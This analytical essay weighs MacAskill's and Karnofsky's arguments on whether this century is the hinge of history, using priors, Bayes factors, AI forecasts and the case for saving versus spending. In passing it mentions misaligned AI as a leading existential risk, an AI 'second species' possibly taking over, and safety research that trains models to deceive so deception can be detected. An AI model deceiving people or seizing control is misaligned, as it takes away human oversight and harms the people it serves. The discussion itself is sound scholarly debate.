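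He deals more briefly with two other doubts about AI forecasts. One is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, with no sign of the explosion he expects. Karnofsky replies that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of history. He cites a model by his colleague David Roodman that extends this acceleration and implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman himself warned that the model fits the Industrial Revolution badly and that people have fewer children as they get richer, which could slow the acceleration. Karnofsky uses the model only to show that such growth is possible. The other doubt is that experts have always said human-level AI was close. He finds that most such predictions were made between 1956 and 1973, too short a period to discredit all later forecasts.

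### This century or the next few thousand years?

MacAskill had already accepted that our time is unusual, in the chapter where he argued against HH. He thinks the fact that we all live on one planet calls for "a major update" toward HH. A single disaster could kill everyone. The population is small compared with that of an interstellar civilization, so any given sum is a larger share of the total. And anyone can reach almost anyone else at once, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years.

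He then qualifies each point. Asteroid strikes that might threaten us happen about once in a hundred million years, and even one of those probably wouldn't kill everyone. Ord's book *The Precipice* attributes almost two-thirds of this century's existential risk to misaligned AI, and a second planet would offer little protection against that. Humanity may also stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and may then remain within the solar system, where messages take hours at most to cross the distances that matter.

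MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument for our influence. If the future depends on a few technologies, people are more likely to discover them when they are inventing things quickly. But he also thinks rapid change makes longtermists' plans harder to carry out than they would be in a stable world. His main caveat is that the argument favors the next few thousand years as a whole and gives no special reason to pick the present.

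This caveat is weaker if growth slows soon, as he thinks it may. Fast progress would then last perhaps three or four centuries, and ours would be one of them. MacAskill could reply that a slowdown also makes it less likely that anyone invents the critical technologies during that period.

In the comments on MacAskill's forum post, Gregory Lewis pointed out that someone deciding whether to save needs to compare the present only with times their savings can reach. This is why MacAskill also considers the restricted hinge claim, which covers only the next 1,000 years. He doubts that claim too, partly because he expects later generations to know more than we do.

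The "wild" argument does not support the restricted claim. People in the 2700s will also be early in the history of the galaxy, and may still live on one planet. Someone who expects the decisive century to be the twenty-seventh and someone who expects it to be the twenty-first have the same timeline in Karnofsky's chart, but they should give opposite advice about saving. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view lacks "the same urgency for our generation", although he thinks small improvements we make now could still have galactic-scale effects.

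The restriction does help him in another way. Only ten centuries are now in competition, so an equal division gives ours 10% before any evidence about AI. That evidence then has much less to overcome than a prior of 1 in 1,000, let alone 1 in 10 million. It is also the only part of his case that favors the first of the ten centuries over the other nine. (MacAskill, who ranks people, would start much lower. The top million out of a hundred billion people is 1 in 100,000.)

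### Does it matter whether our time is the "most" important?

Karnofsky doesn't insist that this century is the single most important. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said it has a really good chance of being the most important and is otherwise "very high up there on the list". In his Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he imagines a series of beings who each make a similar claim. The first bacteria say they live in the most important five-billion-year period, in which bacteria will evolve into complex animals. The first complex animals claim the most important eon, and someone in the Scientific Revolution claims the most important millennium. A digital person in 2080 claims the most important decade, and still more advanced digital people claim the most important day. Karnofsky says they could all be right, because change keeps speeding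 up and each period is shorter than the one before.

MacAskill had already considered and rejected the suggestion that it is enough for our time to be "enormously influential", even if it isn't the most influential. First, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of AI implies that its arrival determines everything that comes after. Anyone who can't believe that we are among the most influential people ever must therefore reject that account too, and would then have different priorities. Second, if a still more influential time lies ahead, longtermists have a reason to save resources for it.

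Karnofsky's example illustrates the second reason. If the digital people of 2080 live in the most important decade, an altruist in the 2020s might do best to save for them. This century would still be the most important, but the people alive near its end would have the greatest influence. The example doesn't prove that saving is better, since early work might affect whether there are any digital people in 2080 and what they value.

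How much it matters whether this is the most important century, or just a very important one, depends on the decision. A government choosing between AI safety and another present problem needs to know only that the stakes are very high and that it can do something about them, so Karnofsky is right that the word "most" isn't essential there. But an altruist with a fund that could last for centuries needs to know how the present compares with every later time when the money could be spent.

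### Would the skeptic's rule mislead the people it matters to?

Presumably some people will live in the most important century. At the end of the August post, Karnofsky says we should distrust any pattern of reasoning that would reliably lead those people to deny it. A skeptic might answer that they could still change their minds if the evidence were overwhelming. Karnofsky replies in a footnote that we shouldn't assume overwhelming evidence will always be there when people need it.

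The best answer is that a rule can be right on average and still fail people in exceptional cases. In the smoke alarm example, the belief that burnt toast set it off is right about 95% of the time and wrong whenever the kitchen is on fire. That doesn't make it a bad belief to hold when the alarm sounds. Similarly, any rule cautious enough to prevent false alarms in ordinary centuries, which are far more common, will sometimes mislead people in an extraordinary one.

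Still, people should respond to a smoke alarm even when toast is the more likely cause. A commenter called ofer made a related point under Karnofsky's July post. In ofer's example, Alice finds that she has been elected president of the United States, and reasons that she is much more likely to be deluded than to be president. The citizens would still want everyone in her position to act as president, because the country needs a working one and the deluded people who give orders do little harm. If false alarms about the hinge of history do equally little harm, people should act on an alarm even when they doubt it. But MacAskill's altruist may lose more by acting on a false alarm, because the money spent on it won't be available when the real hinge arrives.

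## Is the evidence strong enough, and should altruists act now or wait?

Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. If you deal a shuffled pack of cards face up, the order you see had a prior probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, but you are still right to believe your eyes. MacAskill argues that the evidence for HH is different because HH is also "fishy". Suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce this order as any other. But you would expect perfect order if nobody had shuffled the pack, whereas a jumbled order has no such rival explanation.

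For people who seem to live at the hinge of history, the rival explanation is bad reasoning. MacAskill compares two products:

- P(I reason badly) × P(it seems to be the hinge, if I reason badly)
- P(I reason well) × P(it seems to be the hinge, if I reason well)

MacAskill thinks that people who conclude they live at the hinge of history are far more likely to have reasoned badly than well. Hardly anyone lives at the hinge, so good reasoners will rarely conclude that they do, while bad reasoners could reach that conclusion in almost any century.

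He names two biases that could produce the mistake. One is salience. We see what is happening around us, but we take past events for granted and can't picture future ones. His example is Li Si, a philosopher in ancient China who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival lords because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." The example is weaker than it looks, because Li Si was right that the moment mattered a great deal. Qin did unify China, and emperors ruled there for most of the next two thousand years. Li Si was also trying to talk a king into a war, which gave him a reason to exaggerate unrelated to salience.

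The other is confirmation bias. MacAskill counts himself and Parfit among the people who want more action on extinction risk, and these people benefit if others overestimate the risk. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he added that people have often been too afraid of new technology, including trains, bicycles and nuclear power. He called these cases anecdotes and wanted someone to study how often people overreact and underreact.

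### How strong would the evidence have to be?

MacAskill compares the arguments for HH with a randomized medical trial that gives a p-value of 0.05, meaning that if the treatment did nothing, chance would produce a result at least this strong one time in twenty. On reasonable assumptions, such a trial has a Bayes factor of about 3. By convention, a factor of 100 counts as "decisive", and moving from a prior of 1 in 100 million to 10% requires a factor of more than 10 million. The arguments for the time of perils and value lock-in are informal and mostly not backed by data or well-understood mechanisms, and few outside critics had examined them. MacAskill doesn't see why they should count for more than the trial, let alone three million times more.

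The comparison makes large Bayes factors sound rarer than they are, since looking at the cards is enough to overcome a prior of one in 10⁶⁸. The strength of the evidence depends on how often it would turn up if the claim were false. MacAskill's 2019 post estimated this from the past 10,000 years. If only one of those hundred centuries gave people strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the hinge, the false alarm rate is about 1% and the Bayes factor is at most 100. He thought this assumption was generous to the hinge claim, given the founding of the great religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars. If five centuries gave people such evidence, the maximum falls to 20.

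But this method treats all apparent evidence alike. Past false alarms matter less when we can examine the evidence directly, and nobody in the Reformation had seen a machine do scientific research. The specific evidence about AI could raise the odds that this century is the most important by a factor of more than 100, or by much less if the argument fails at a later step.

Gregory Lewis raised a different problem in a 2020 exchange on the forum. MacAskill had put the probability that we live at the most influential time at 0.1% to 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". He had updated heavily on how early we are, the fact that we all live on one planet, and fast growth. Starting from 1 in 100 million, reaching even 0.1% requires a Bayes factor of about 100,000. (The range was for centuries and the prior is for people, but when Lewis asked MacAskill whether his view was nearer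 0.1% or one in a million, he chose 0.1%.) Those considerations are informal too, and MacAskill attaches caveats to all of them. Lewis asked why, if they can justify a factor of 100,000, arguments about AI couldn't justify the remaining hundred or so.

Lewis also doubted that anyone could know the result so precisely. The priors MacAskill mentions range from one in a million trillion to 1 in 100 million, a span of ten orders of magnitude, and the update is also hard to estimate. If the central estimate is 0.3% but the odds could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction, Lewis roughly calculates a more than 20% chance that the correct odds of HH are better than even.

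MacAskill replied that he hadn't meant to sound confident. He agreed with Lewis that people should start from an overall judgment of the question and treat the base rate as a reason to lower it. This is a large concession, because it makes the base rate one argument among several instead of the starting point.

The next table applies the odds formula to three priors. Neither MacAskill nor Karnofsky made this calculation.

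| Prior | What it is a prior for | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Result with a factor of 3 | Result with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | We are among the million most influential of a hundred trillion people | About 11 million | 3 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | This century launches a galaxy-wide civilization | 111 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1 in 80 | This is the most important of the centuries that could sustain today's growth | About 9 | 4% | 56% |

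The first row is about people and the others are about centuries, so the rows are not competing estimates of one claim. The last row assumes that the most important century will certainly fall in the period of fast growth. If that is only 10% likely, the prior is 1 in 800, and evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 raises it to 11%.

Some evidence could be counted twice. The prior of 1 in 80 already reflects fast growth, and the prior of 1 in 1,000 reflects how early we are. A Bayes factor applied to these priors should therefore exclude those facts, which leaves mainly the evidence about AI. MacAskill's factor of 100, by contrast, was an allowance for all the apparent evidence together.

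### How has the evidence about AI changed?

AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI is also speeding up AI research. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research. At the same time, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that this acceleration brings new dangers, and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

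Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that experts disagreed widely and that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates fit Karnofsky's claim about this century, but because the forecasts assume that such AI arrives by 2100, they don't show how likely that is.

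All of this is much stronger evidence that transformative AI is near than that its effects will be permanent. If transformative AI were certain to arrive this century, Karnofsky's probability for the galactic version of his claim would rise only from 17% to 25%, unless the evidence also made lock-in more likely. HH also requires that people alive now can steer the outcome, and that they can achieve far more with each unit of resources than nearly everyone who comes later.

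### What do MacAskill and Karnofsky say now?

*Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, January 2020) lists among its interview topics why AI stood out "a bit less" for MacAskill as a pivotal technology. Five years later he told 80,000 Hours, "I've really changed my view on AI timelines," and said he now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He cited AI systems that did well on tests of machine-learning research, and steady growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

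He also gave an argument specific to the present, which he had said in his chapter was missing from the case for HH. AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. Investment can grow that fast only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually rapid progress toward AGI. This partly answers his earlier objection that fast growth favors the next few thousand years as a whole. He added that superforecasters don't share many of his current views.

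MacAskill said that his timelines had changed and that inside-view reasoning had predicted events better. Those claims are narrower than the heading 80,000 Hours gave this part of the transcript, "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". Someone can accept both claims without believing that we are among the million most influential people ever.

MacAskill's recent work does address permanence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. The dangers it discusses include value lock-in and technologies that concentrate power. These are still mostly arguments about mechanisms nobody has observed, the kind of evidence MacAskill discounted in his chapter.

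Karnofsky still expects AI to be momentous. In July 2025, he said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that we may be about to introduce "the second advanced species ever". He argued that humans run the planet because they invent technology, so another species that could do the same might take over. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, opened his summary with Karnofsky's phrase "maybe humanity's most important event ever".

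Karnofsky thinks automated AI research is the best warning sign, partly because AI companies already test it in their daily work. He sees a 50% chance that, once AI systems match humans at this research, the next six to twelve months will bring as much progress as several earlier years. The main counterargument is that a million extra researchers would still have to share the same computer chips.

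Karnofsky also said more about whether people can steer the outcome. Work on AI safety used to be mostly theory and persuasion, but he now lists 39 concrete projects, such as training AI models to deceive so that researchers can learn how to detect deception. Researchers can often measure whether such work succeeds. This is better evidence that money can help than anything available in 2021, though a successful project doesn't guarantee a better long-run future. Karnofsky has a personal stake, since he works at Anthropic, where his wife is president and a cofounder.

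### The case for investing

Even if we can do a lot of good now, MacAskill thinks there is a strong initial case for saving. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, a tiny part of a future that could last for billions of years. But the world economy would grow too. If returns exceeded its growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy would become only about seven times larger over that period.

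The relevant figure depends on what the money is for. Someone who wants to buy a medicine whose price stays the same can buy 17,000 times as much by waiting. Someone who wants to influence governments or a new technology has to compete with others who have also become richer, so the figure of seven is more relevant. In that case, spending now is better if a given share of the world's wealth can do more than seven times as much good today as it could two centuries from now.

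MacAskill's second argument is that opportunities have been getting better. He imagines a well-educated European in 1600 who believed that witches could summon storms, werewolves lived in Belgium and piles of straw produced mice. This person knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and probably thought slavery was natural. MacAskill would want this person to pass resources on to us instead of trying to improve the distant future directly.

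MacAskill thinks the same holds, less clearly, for someone in 1920 or 1970. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. We still lack good answers to basic questions, such as how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. People in the future will probably know more, so he expects them to do more good with the same resources. He doesn't think altruists should wait forever, because learning will slow down and every delay leaves less of the future to influence.

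The moral part of this argument depends on what moral progress is. In 2019 MacAskill conceded that if values are just what each person cares about, a Victorian might sensibly prefer to promote Victorian values right away. Leaving the money to us would fund aims the Victorian didn't share.

Mogensen doubts that the comparison with 1600 establishes a trend. MacAskill says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, or people in 1200 more influential than people in 800. His evidence is mostly that we are more influential than everyone before us, which is the sort of claim we should distrust if we accept his base-rate argument. Shlegeris adds that the trend can't continue forever. If influence rises because extinction risk is rising, that risk must eventually fall close to zero for humanity to have a long future.

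Mogensen's main objection is that the line between spending and investing is unclear. But suppose the line were clear, and the good people can do by spending had risen over the centuries while the good they can do by investing had always equaled it. The trend would then give us no reason to prefer investing today.

The two can stay equal while opportunities improve and money earns interest only if savings lose value over time, for instance because governments confiscate them or later trustees use them for something else. Mogensen's example therefore shows that MacAskill's argument needs a reason to think the money will reach people who use it well, and the fact that later people know more isn't such a reason.

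As Shlegeris pointed out, the power to invest for a very long time would be an exceptional opportunity, so a low prior counts against it too. A fund that starts with one hundred-thousandth of the world's wealth and grows one percentage point a year faster than total wealth would own about a fifth of it after 1,000 years. MacAskill himself mentions the possibility of ending up with "a significant fraction of global wealth". His definition of influentialness excludes investment, so the objection applies to using his case against HH as an argument for saving, not to the case itself.

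### What if transformative AI is only years away?

Short timelines weaken the case for saving for centuries, because AI could determine how the future goes before anyone spends the money. As a rough calculation, suppose a unit of resources does the same good whenever someone spends it, but each year brings some chance of an event that makes savings useless. With a 5% return, saving does less expected good than spending now once that chance exceeds about 4.8% a year. If only the fund's share of the world's wealth matters, and that share grows by 1% a year, the threshold is about 1% a year.

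A 50% chance of such an event within ten years is equivalent to 6.7% a year, so spending is better on either measure. A 50% chance by 2047, the superforecasters' median date, is a little over 3% a year, so saving is better on the first measure and spending on the second. But these forecasts are about what AI can do, and highly capable AI would not necessarily make savings useless. Savers may also earn far more than 5% if they invest in AI before it transforms the economy.

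Waiting a few years is easier to defend. Shlegeris thinks the year someone builds the first superintelligence will probably be more influential than the present one. He quotes an example from Ord, in which someone spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then learns that another problem mattered more. Shlegeris therefore favors building a field of researchers who will be ready when the time comes. MacAskill's definition could count much of this field-building as investment, but it is very different from leaving money in a fund for thousands of years with no particular plan.

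Within a few years, AI might also provide the knowledge that MacAskill expected from later generations, so an altruist could wait and ask the AI what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that we can't always leave these problems to future AI systems. For example, people have to decide who will control the first such systems before they can ask the systems for advice. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that he had found the seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 "pie-in-the-sky", and that he was wrong, because the work became enormously influential. This shows that early work can shape a debate, but not that it made AI safer.

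Acting now doesn't require believing that HH is likely. In 2019 MacAskill thought it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if HH were true, even if the chance of living at the most influential time were only 0.1%. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that some people would see a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century as enough to justify much of what Open Philanthropy was doing, but added, "I'm not really sure it does".
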